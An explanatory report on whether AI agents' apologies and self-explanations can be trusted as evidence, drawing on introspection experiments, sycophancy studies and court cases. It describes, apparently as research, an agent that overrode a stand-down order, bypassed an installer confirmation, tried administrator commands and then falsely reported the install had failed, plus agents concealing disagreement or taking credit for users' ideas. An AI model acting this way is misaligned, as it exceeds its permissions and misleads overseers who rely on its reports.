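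People sometimes confess to damage they didn't do. In 1996, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. None had pressed it, yet 69% signed a confession, 28% came to believe they were guilty, and 9% invented details of how it happened. The only penalty threatened was a phone call from the professor in charge, so the students risked far less by confessing than suspects in court cases usually do.

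People explain their own choices more accurately in some conditions. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real cause was prominent and plausible, though an outsider would then be right too. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report accurately on what is in their minds during a task, and less accurately when asked for reasons later. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stocking result. Shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one when they saw no difference, in which case "it seemed better" was a fair report of why they chose it. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with an interviewer who guided people back through the moment of choosing, and those people detected 80% of the swaps. The questioning helped because they could remember making the choice.

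### The same assumptions applied to an agent

Instead of such a memory, an agent has its transcript, or whatever part of it remains. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and offered to provide correct information "this time", though the conversation contained no record of any earlier answer. In another of the paper's examples, a chatbot running Meta's Llama model told a user that it couldn't provide links because of copyright. When the user objected, it replied that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy and should not have mentioned copyright.

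Unlike human memory, a transcript doesn't fade or change with retelling. When the same model rereads it, the model also recomputes much the same internal states it had when it chose the command. Those states may still contain traces of what caused the choice, even if the model can't report them.

The assumption that admitting fault harms the speaker's interests holds less well for agents. An agent that admits fault loses no money, liberty or legal claim. Its developer might retrain or withdraw it, but that harms the agent's interests only if avoiding it is among the agent's goals. Admitting fault may even help the agent. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by machines, found that systems that blame themselves mostly regain more trust than systems that blame something else. In one study it covers, denials scored lowest for likeability and for people's willingness to use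 the system. If the people who rate a model's answers during training share these preferences, training will reward self-blame whether or not the model was at fault. An agent's admission is therefore not a statement against interest in the sense that leads courts to trust one, unless developers attach a real penalty or reward to it, as they try to do with trained confessions.

Magnus and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's apologies could still be informative if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, or refused to apologise when it had made none. In their example, Copilot failed the second condition because it apologised before it had any information about whether it was at fault.

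It is also unclear who is speaking. Many copies of a model run at once, and none has information about what the others are doing unless somebody passes it on. Ashley St. Clair is suing xAI over sexual images of her that its chatbot Grok generated. TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* reports her allegation that Grok confirmed her images would "not be used or altered without explicit consent" in future responses. More images followed, and The Independent quotes her complaint: "This was a lie." Only xAI could have kept that promise, because the copy that wrote it had no control over the copies that answered other users.

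However, the copies share weights and therefore a policy. If one copy says that it tends to guess table names, its statement could be good evidence about every copy, even if it is speaking in a fresh session and deleted nothing itself. The statement would be much weaker evidence of why another copy deleted a particular table last week. Treating the copies as a single continuous speaker is therefore partly justified when the question is about their policy, but not when it is about a particular act.

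### Whether anyone is there to confess

Some writers think these difficulties settle the question. In January 2026, news outlets reported that Grok had apologised for making sexualised images of children. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked for the apology and that xAI itself had said nothing. Another user asked for a "defiant non-apology" and got one. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) concluded more generally that "An LLM cannot apologize. It cannot confess." xAI could do both, and had done so in July 2025, when it issued its own long apology for Grok's antisemitic posts (Browning 2026).

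Magnus and colleagues defend this position in more detail. They argue that apologising is an act, like an umpire calling a player out, and that it requires standing and a first-person point of view, which chatbots lack. But they think users can treat a chatbot's factual statements as if they were testimony and then check them against the world, just as stargazers can use Orion's belt to find their way around the sky without believing in a giant hunter. By contrast, Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* calls chatbots "bullshit machines" even when their output is right. It uses the term in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true.

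Others treat the words as data about a system. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* takes this approach, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It counts an explanation as grounded if the mechanism it names matches what can be measured, and leaves open whether the model understands anything. This seems the better approach for an investigator, because a statement's likelihood ratio doesn't depend on whether anyone meant it. A smoke alarm has no beliefs and cannot testify, yet its sound is good evidence of a fire. An agent's "I'm sorry" may likewise be evidence, even though the sceptics are right that it is neither remorse nor a binding promise. The comparison also shows a limit of this approach, since manufacturers test alarms against real smoke, while comparable rates for agents' statements are still missing.

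### Machine statements in court

US courts have traditionally treated machine-generated records as outside the hearsay rule because the rule assumes a human speaker, according to the law firm Kilpatrick. That approach works better for a device that measures blood chemistry than for a system that writes an account of its own conduct. Such an account may need cross-examination, but the rule that would require it doesn't apply. A blog post from Pace Haub Law describes such output as mirroring human speech without memory or intent.

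Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over false statements that its AI products made about him, including invented accusations of rape. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to showing falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe what the AI said about itself but not what it said about him, and that he might have manipulated it into the admission. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She would not rule out that the AI could "review and understand its own programming and design" and had reported it accurately.

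The ruling is limited, because at that stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Adams wrote that the circumstances of the admission could be examined again once both sides had exchanged evidence. The parties could then check the user count against Google's records. The count looks doubtful, because a chatbot normally has no access to other users' conversations. The alleged bias is harder to check. As a public figure, Starbuck must prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly ignored the risk. He is therefore offering a chatbot's words as evidence of what people at Google intended, which works only if the chatbot had accurate information about its makers' reasons as well as its own design.

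When a company adopts a machine's words, there is little doubt about who is speaking. Above the Law's *Judge Rejects 'ChatGPT Wrote My Confession' Defense* describes an auto parts company that admitted in writing that it had fired a worker for discussing pay, then blamed ChatGPT for the admission. The judge did not accept this defense.

Lawmakers have not filled the gap. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would set reliability standards for AI output that amounts to an expert opinion, but it might not cover an agent's account of its own mistake. According to Proskauer, the responsible committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. Kamaria (2026), in *Suggestion Regarding Proposed Rule 707*, told the rule-makers that a court can at best use logs to trace what an agent did, and that rerunning the agent, even from a saved state, starts a new sequence of events. Kamaria is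 a consultant promoting her own scale for grading such records, but her point is sound for a single episode, though not necessarily for the agent's underlying policy.

### Where the blame goes

An agent's apology could mislead people about responsibility even if no court admits it as evidence. User Mag argued that quoting Grok's apology gave the impression that somebody had taken responsibility when nobody had. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* supports part of this worry. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases of harm involving AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI itself in at least one case. In a case of lost data, one juror assigned 65% of the fault to the AI because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and gave no separate blame to the company that ran it.

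The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. One juror had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The second time, the juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the company. Part of that is arithmetic, since removing one party raises the others' percentages, but in 27% the victim or user took on more blame than this explains.

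Those jurors saw no apology. *AI: "It's My Fault" or "It's Not My Fault"?*, a master's thesis (Liao, 2026), tested apologies from an AI that had made a mistake while working in a team with people. After the apology, participants assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to its human teammates, even when the AI blamed outside causes. But every version of the experiment included an apology, so the change might have come partly from asking people a second time.

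Blaming an AI more doesn't always mean blaming people less. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming one party to an accident reduced blame for the other, whether the other was human or machine. But in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), average blame for the AI rose from 49 to 68 when it had more freedom to act, while blame for its developer, already at 78, did not fall. People may be more willing to excuse someone who works alongside a machine than the company that built it. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, often distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when assigning fault, so some people may not be persuaded when an agent writes "I take full responsibility".

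## Can a model tell what caused its own action?

An agent can write "I take full responsibility" without any information about why it acted. The statement "I guessed that the deletion would affect only staging" makes a stronger claim, because it describes something that happened inside the model before the command appeared. Someone reading the log can only infer whether that happened. The agent can do better only if it has privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that nobody could reliably work out from its outward behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, presents this access as a hypothesis and also reports evidence against it.

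### The argument that it cannot

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models have no access to what caused their outputs. When someone asks a model to explain an output, such as a delete command, the model runs again to generate the explanation. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the weights, the training data or the activations, which are the numbers the network computed while producing the output. The second run's text can't reflect that information unless the run can use it. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", because it stands outside the output it seems to explain. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, since the model predicts both in the same way.

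Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. Asking an agent whether its own excuse is true is the same kind of check.

The argument is right that an explanation is another run of the model. But it holds only if that run can't access the activations behind the first output, and in a continuing conversation it usually can.

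### What the second run can reach

OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give confessions, which are separate reports rewarded only for honesty. They note in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the confessing model has the same weights as the model that acted. It can also use the activations from the original act, including any reasoning it never put into words.

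A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes new activations for every token. It also computes a key for each token, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the information itself. The model compares later tokens with these keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. The software usually stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them.

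Suppose an agent writes a command that deletes the orders table. The activations just before the table's name contain the model's prediction of that name and some of the information that led to it. When the user asks "why?", the model can attend to those positions while it writes its answer, so it can draw on more than the visible words. If the software has discarded the keys and values stored for those positions, the model recomputes them from the same text and gets almost the same numbers. The user's question can't change them, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

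The channel is limited, however, because each layer can read only what earlier tokens had produced by that same depth. If information first emerged in the late layers when the agent chose its command, only late layers can read it when the agent answers, and few remain to turn it into a report. Some causes also leave no trace in the activations. When the software picks at random among several likely tokens, it does so outside the network, so the activations may contain the odds of each token but not the reason that one was picked.

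Even if a model can access its earlier activations, it may not use them. Barak and colleagues hope to test whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's. If it did no better on its own, the shared activations would not be making its confessions more accurate.

The reply also depends on what has happened to the conversation since the act.

| When someone asks "why?" | What the answering model can use |
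|---|---|
| Same model, full transcript | The text, and the activations from the act |
| Same model, reasoning removed | The command, and activations recomputed without the reasoning |
| Same model, after compaction | The summary, and whatever text followed it |
| Same model, log pasted into a new session | The log, and activations recomputed in new surroundings |
| Different model | The text, and its own activations on reading it |

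When the agent wrote its command, the activations at each word depended on the reasoning before it. Once the interface strips that reasoning, the model recomputes those activations from a text without the reasoning that led to the command. If a different model answers, its activations may show how it would process the log, but that model did not choose the command, so Sarkar's argument applies in full.

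### A sum with the true working visible

A model can give a false account of its own process even when it has the whole conversation in context. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an unusually clear case, in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activation that represent something recognisable, and followed how these contributed to the answer.

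The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the sum was somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn at school.

This is confabulation in a case where the real cause could be observed. The explanation was fluent and the answer was correct, so nobody reading the conversation would have had a reason to doubt either. The false account probably came from training text, which contains many explanations of sums by carrying the one. None of that text describes the parallel paths, which developed because they produced correct answers. The model therefore seems to have learned how to explain addition separately from how to do it.

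An agent might still find it easier to explain why it acted than how it did a sum. Sarkar points out that people rarely explain their behaviour in terms of neurology, and that their explanations mostly serve their purpose anyway. Someone who asks why an agent deleted a table wants to know which facts and goals led to the deletion, not how the agent's circuits worked. But the model's account of the sum was wrong even by this standard, because it described ordinary steps that had not taken place. An explanation such as "I saw an error, so I reset the database" also describes ordinary steps, and could be false in the same way.

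### Planting a concept and asking about it

In most cases nobody can see the true cause, so nobody can tell whether a correct self-report was a lucky guess. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this by creating an internal state in the model himself and then asking the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first posted in October 2025, reports a series of these experiments on nine Claude models.

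Lindsey first recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, called a concept vector, that roughly represents bread. Adding this vector to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation activates the concept even though the word appears nowhere in the text. Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" in this way, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

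Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 concepts. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the injection from its own odd choice of words. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the standard models reported detecting a thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement can't explain the result.

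The failures matter as much as the successes for judging an agent's explanations. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept was shaping its words even though its report about itself was wrong. The successful reports also contained details that Lindsey could not verify, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", and he warns that the model may have made them up.

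The result also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. People who question an agent after a deletion can't tell it in advance what kind of internal event to look for.

### The word the model had not chosen

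Lindsey's next experiment comes closer to an agent explaining its own action. He gave a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Then he wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually said they hadn't meant to say the word and apologised.

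He then ran the same conversation again, but injected the concept vector for bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced reply. The visible text was identical, but Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason why it had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model confidently gave a plausible reason. In another, the reason was so strange that the model then withdrew it.

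In control experiments, injecting the concept for a different word did not have the same effect, so the injected concept had to match the forced word. Injecting the right concept after the forced reply, while the model was processing Lindsey's question, did not work either. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection hadn't simply overwritten what it was reading. To decide whether it had meant the word, the model must have checked the word against its own earlier activations, which is the kind of access that Sarkar's argument rules out.

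Lindsey had typed the word himself, and the model accepted it as its own because of the vector he had planted. The model's explanation mentioned neither cause. The model had enough access to its internal state to answer "did you mean to?", though a researcher could manipulate that answer. It then made up an answer to "why?", much as people did when they gave reasons for choosing photographs they had not chosen.

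The check in this experiment compares a word with what the model was about to write, so "I meant to say it" does not amount to intent as this report has defined it. Suppose an agent mistakes the live database for the test copy and writes a command to wipe it. The command fits the agent's earlier activations because wiping that database is what it was about to do. A working check would report the command as intended, just as it would for an agent that wanted the customer's data gone. The check might help with other accidents, such as when a bug or an attacker inserted the command, or when the software happened to pick a very unlikely token.

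### When the comparison takes place

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for the stored information itself. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B an open-ended request, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and wrote the start of its answer themselves ("Haggis is"). They told the model to finish the answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning. It usually noticed, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five topics used for this part of the test.

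The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the other. In all eight topics where they tried the opposite, they got the model to disown answers it had written freely. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just as the model began to assess it. The model therefore makes the comparison when it reports, using information stored before it answered.

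It is less clear what that stored information is. G. and Lindsey describe it as the model's intention to discuss a topic. But the keys and values for a question also encode the question's own words, so the replacement may have made it seem that the user had asked about haggis. The model could then have been comparing its answer with the question, which an outsider can also do. Lindsey's forced-word test is stronger on this point because the model could still repeat the original sentence.

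Both experiments used short, artificial exchanges. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how this recognition behaves in agents, whose own words alternate with long stretches of tool output and file contents. A coding agent may have read thousands of lines between making a decision and being asked about it. Detection is also far from complete in stronger models. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and Mahajan (2026) inserted text that opposed Claude Opus 4.5's preferences. When prompted to look, the model flagged the text in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms.

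### Noticing that something is odd

Other researchers have repeated the injected-concept test on models whose weights anyone can download. Most find that the models do detect something, but the researchers disagree about what it is.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B could detect and name concepts injected into them, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%, and neither reported one when there was none. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual and then given a stock answer, because if they had partly identified the concept, their wrong guesses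 should have been related to it.

An agent's explanation could go wrong in the same way. An agent might correctly detect that something about a deletion it made was unusual, then give the most common human explanation for such moments and write "I panicked". Nobody has shown that this happened at Replit, but it would explain how an agent's account could be partly based on an internal state and still give the wrong cause.

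Even the detection may be less specific than it looks. In one setting, Lederman and Mahowald found that injections also led Qwen to agree in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it agreed with either claim, so a tendency to agree with strange questions explained only some of the effect. Yes-or-no questions such as "did you detect it?" tend to draw a "yes", so *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) instead alters a model's answer and checks whether the model reacts without being asked.

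In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition to Lindsey's test in which they left the model's activations unchanged and instead told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't distinguish the prompt instruction from a change to their activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports could come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular, rather than from monitoring internal states specifically. They argue that passing the original test does not demonstrate introspection, though they don't claim that the models lack it.

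They also re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models or better. An agent's accurate statement about itself could likewise come from the text it was given rather than from access to its own activations. If an error message appears in the log just before a deletion, "I was reacting to the error" may be correct, but anyone reading the log could infer the same thing.

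*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how Gemma3-27B detects injected thoughts. A group of features in later layers pushes the model to answer "No" by default when asked about them. Features in earlier layers respond to many different kinds of disturbance and suppress that default when active. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits the finding that models can detect an injection and then guess "apple". The circuit is more than a simple bias towards "yes", but because it responds to many kinds of disturbance, it is also roughly what Singh and colleagues had suspected.

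The same study found that training can hide the ability as well as create it. The model could not detect injections before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training also teaches models to refuse some requests and to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation and asked about them later. The model nearly always denied noticing anything, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and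 false alarms hardly increased.

So an agent's statement that it has no insight into why it acted may also be a trained phrase. On the Qwen result, Lederman and Mahowald caution that injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model has recognised anything.

### Training models to describe their own computations

If ordinary models have some access to what caused their actions but rarely use it, developers could train them to use it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using questions whose answers they could check by experiment.

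One of their tasks resembles asking an agent what caused its action. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a hint, such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of Qwen and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the result from the question.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint, exactly right | Effect of changing internal activations, exactly right |
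|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Untrained Qwen predicted that the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it did about half the time. An agent without this training might likewise deny that a line in its instructions had affected it. The trained copy did better than Llama, which suggests that it was using information about its own workings that Llama lacked.

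A model's advantage in explaining itself may come merely from similarity. In another task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what individual features of Llama-3.1-8B represent. An older version of Llama and a version trained for chat did about as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B itself. Qwen did worse, and so did a Llama model almost nine times the size. Close relatives seem to share most of the advantage because they represent things in much the same way.

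In other tests the advantage disappears. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how each would behave if its prompt were different. Each model got better at predicting its own behaviour, but the other model predicted it just as well after training on the same claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their choices are, than that of other models. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models. Whether a model has an advantage probably depends on what it is asked about, since a hint in a quiz may leave a stronger trace inside the model than a general habit of behaviour does.

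Accuracy matters more to an investigator than whether the access is privileged. If a second model trained on the same evidence predicts just as well what would have changed the agent's command, it may even be the better source, because nobody has trained it to apologise for that command. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the original model and left the original unchanged, so their method would give investigators a separate tool but wouldn't make the agent that wrote "I guessed" any more reliable. The researchers say investigators should still check the tool against experiments when the stakes are high.

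### How far the access reaches

The PocketOS agent's "guessed" is a report and not an inference only if the model represented its own uncertainty when it chose the command, that state remained available, and the model read it correctly when Crane asked. The experiments show that something like this can sometimes happen with a single planted concept in a short conversation. They don't show it for a belief about a database, or for a goal, after a long coding session. The PocketOS agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the models Lindsey tested. He found that the most capable models generally did best, so its access may have been better than theirs, but a 20% success rate with words like "bread" isn't enough to estimate how reliable it was.

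A closer test would inject a belief instead of a word. Researchers could give an agent a database that might or might not be a test copy, inject a representation of "this is the test copy", let it run the delete command and ask why. If the agent cited that belief after this injection, but not after an unrelated injection or after only reading the log, its explanation would depend on the real cause. Lindsey suggests extending his method to whole statements and to preferences, though it isn't yet clear how well researchers can isolate either in a model's activations.

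Researchers have so far shown that models have some access to their own internal states, but it is limited and unreliable. A model can sometimes tell whether a piece of text fits what it was about to write, or whether something inside it was unusual. An agent's stated reason for a deletion goes well beyond both, so without other evidence it deserves about as much weight as an informed guess by someone who has read the same log.

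## How much does the account depend on who asks and how?

An agent at the University of Cincinnati gave three different explanations for the same twelve minutes of unauthorised work. It ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and handled daily tasks for a research lab. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs what it did from system logs.

The lab's head had asked his agents about a new developer tool, and this agent recommended "immediate installation". A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the first one's work and objected, and the head agreed to wait. The second agent then ordered the first to stand down, and the first acknowledged the order. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The first agent presented the tool as the solution to the lab's technical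 problems. The head answered "continué", meaning "keep talking".

The agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first command in the same turn. The installer stopped to ask whether to proceed, so the agent reran it with an option that skips confirmation. This added 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's own 17. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried to run a command as administrator, which the system blocked. The head noticed and told it to stop.

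| When | What prompted the account | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Just after it stopped | The head asked why it was installing something he had not approved | It had misread "continué" as permission |
| 18 hours later | No question; it sent a message to the reviewing agent | The installation had failed because a required program was missing |
| In a later debrief | The head's structured questions | It had overridden a direct order, "a classic case of motivated reasoning" |

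The unprompted message did not mention the order, and it wrongly reported that the installation had failed, although the 107 components were on the disk. It also described the administrator block as a technical problem for the lab to solve. The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide package, but nobody found the other components or the damaged registry until three days after the incident.

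The debrief sounds more honest, but the reasons it gives may still be wrong. The agent introduced part of its explanation with "My flawed logic was likely", which suggests it was guessing. It also said that, just before the thread arrived, it had "independently concluded" that the lab's systems were brittle, but in the published log it first says this afterwards. It may have reached the conclusion earlier, or it may have constructed the sequence later to make a better story.

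The accounts also differ in a way that matters for intent. If the agent misread "continué", it believed it had permission. But in the debrief, it said it had already decided to install the tool and interpreted the word to suit that decision. The log is consistent with both accounts.

Cuadros and Maiga treat the debrief as a narrative shaped by the questions. They recommend structured questioning because an unprompted report may repeat the framing the agent had during the task. This is sensible advice for finding out which rules an agent broke, but the incident doesn't show that structured questions make an agent's stated reasons more accurate. The audience also changed between the accounts, and the reviewing agent had sent a formal correction whose language the debriefed agent could have borrowed.

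They also say a single incident can't establish how often such failures happen, what computation produced this one, or whether the thread caused it. The agent had unrestricted command-line access, conflicting instructions ("Ask first" and "Be resourceful before asking") and an earlier preference for the tool. Cuadros built the system and took part in the incident, which is another reason to rely on the logs.

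### Grok's reasons for its suspension

Grok gave more explanations for an event it had even less information about. X, the Elon Musk platform where Grok answers users, briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, lists the reasons Grok gave users, including technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct and wrong answers that users had flagged. Grok told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters and led it to respond bluntly about Gaza. NDTV quotes another message in which Grok said it "was never suspended" and called the screenshot fake.

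Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing the matter down, but the second remark is plausible, because X carried out the suspension and Grok would have had no record of the decision unless somebody supplied one. The public also had little to check Grok's answers against. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that there was no official explanation, while Gizmodo says that X vaguely cited "inappropriate posts".

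### Agreeing with the questioner

Many people asked Grok about the suspension in separate conversations, so it had different text to continue each time. A question often contains a theory of what happened. Human raters tend to reward agreement, so training can make a model more likely to adopt that theory. Researchers call this sycophancy.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether models can be talked out of their own choices. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better one and gave a reason. In one condition, Wu calmly told them they had preferred the other reply and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. In a second condition, Wu described their choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with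 usable results, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%.

The 91.4% is a rate of changed preferences, not false confessions, but it suggests that pressure is more dangerous than a simple factual error in the question. "I think you ignored the rule, and you should reconsider your answer" both applies pressure and suggests a fault.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that even a mild challenge like "Are you sure?" often leads a model to change its answer, although the question contains no new information. It points out that a user who agreed would be unlikely to ask again. The model may therefore be treating the user's doubt as evidence that it was wrong. That inference is reasonable in ordinary conversation but a bad one when the user is only testing an explanation.

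A model can also appear to agree with a user when its reasoning contains disagreement. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong user suggestions to standard tests of agents. In simulated customer service, the reasoning of three Gemini models contained disagreement with the user in about 92% of runs. In 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent never mentioned the disagreement to the user.

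In coding tasks, agents sometimes presented the user's wrong idea as their own. One user suggested changing how a form cleans usernames, and the agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". Wu and colleagues found that both models they examined made such first-person claims more than twice as often when the prompt included a wrong suggestion as when the same tasks came without one. Another language model classified the claims, so the exact rates may be off. If following the user's idea had destroyed data, the agent would have taken the blame by writing "I thought", without mentioning that the idea came from the user.

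*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions that came with a user's suggestion. When the suggestion affected the answer, nine of the models acknowledged its influence only 1% to 31% of the time. An investigator should therefore search the transcript for suggestions from the user, even when the agent mentions none.

### Admitting faults that were never there

Some models confess to things they have not done when the question names the fault. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute asked ordinary models about four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to each behaviour in 17.5% to 20% of 40 questions. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

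Changing one word in a question can change a model's answer. Llama-3.3-70B answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" A version that researchers had trained to have such an objective gave the same answers, so neither question distinguished the two models.

The smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed with three claims that can't all be true: that it had been trained to underperform only on one coding benchmark, that it had been trained to underperform only on a set of mathematics problems, and that it underperformed on everything. Three other ordinary models in the same comparison made no false admissions on these questions. The rate of false admissions therefore depends heavily on the model, so an investigator needs to measure it for the model that caused the damage.

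### The apology and the role

Models also learn the form of an apology from the many public apologies and incident reports in their training text, which usually give a cause, accept responsibility and promise to change. A model can reproduce this form without information about what caused the harm. When Lindsey asked models whether they had meant a word that he had inserted into their replies, his grading instructions counted an apology as a denial of intent. That is reasonable for one out-of-place word, but it would be a mistake after real damage, because an agent can apologise for something it meant to do.

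The prompt can also give the model a role, as when Grok wrote both an apology and a refusal to apologise on request. In Cincinnati, the agent described a technical obstacle to another agent but answered its employer in terms of discipline. Nobody tested whether the audience caused this difference.

Experiments show that how a model responds to a statement depends on whose words the model takes it to be. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the same claim, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory. Changing the source in this way made models significantly more likely to reject the claim explicitly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B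 never flagged the error when it appeared in its own reasoning, but flagged it in 87% of 30 problems when it appeared as a memory.

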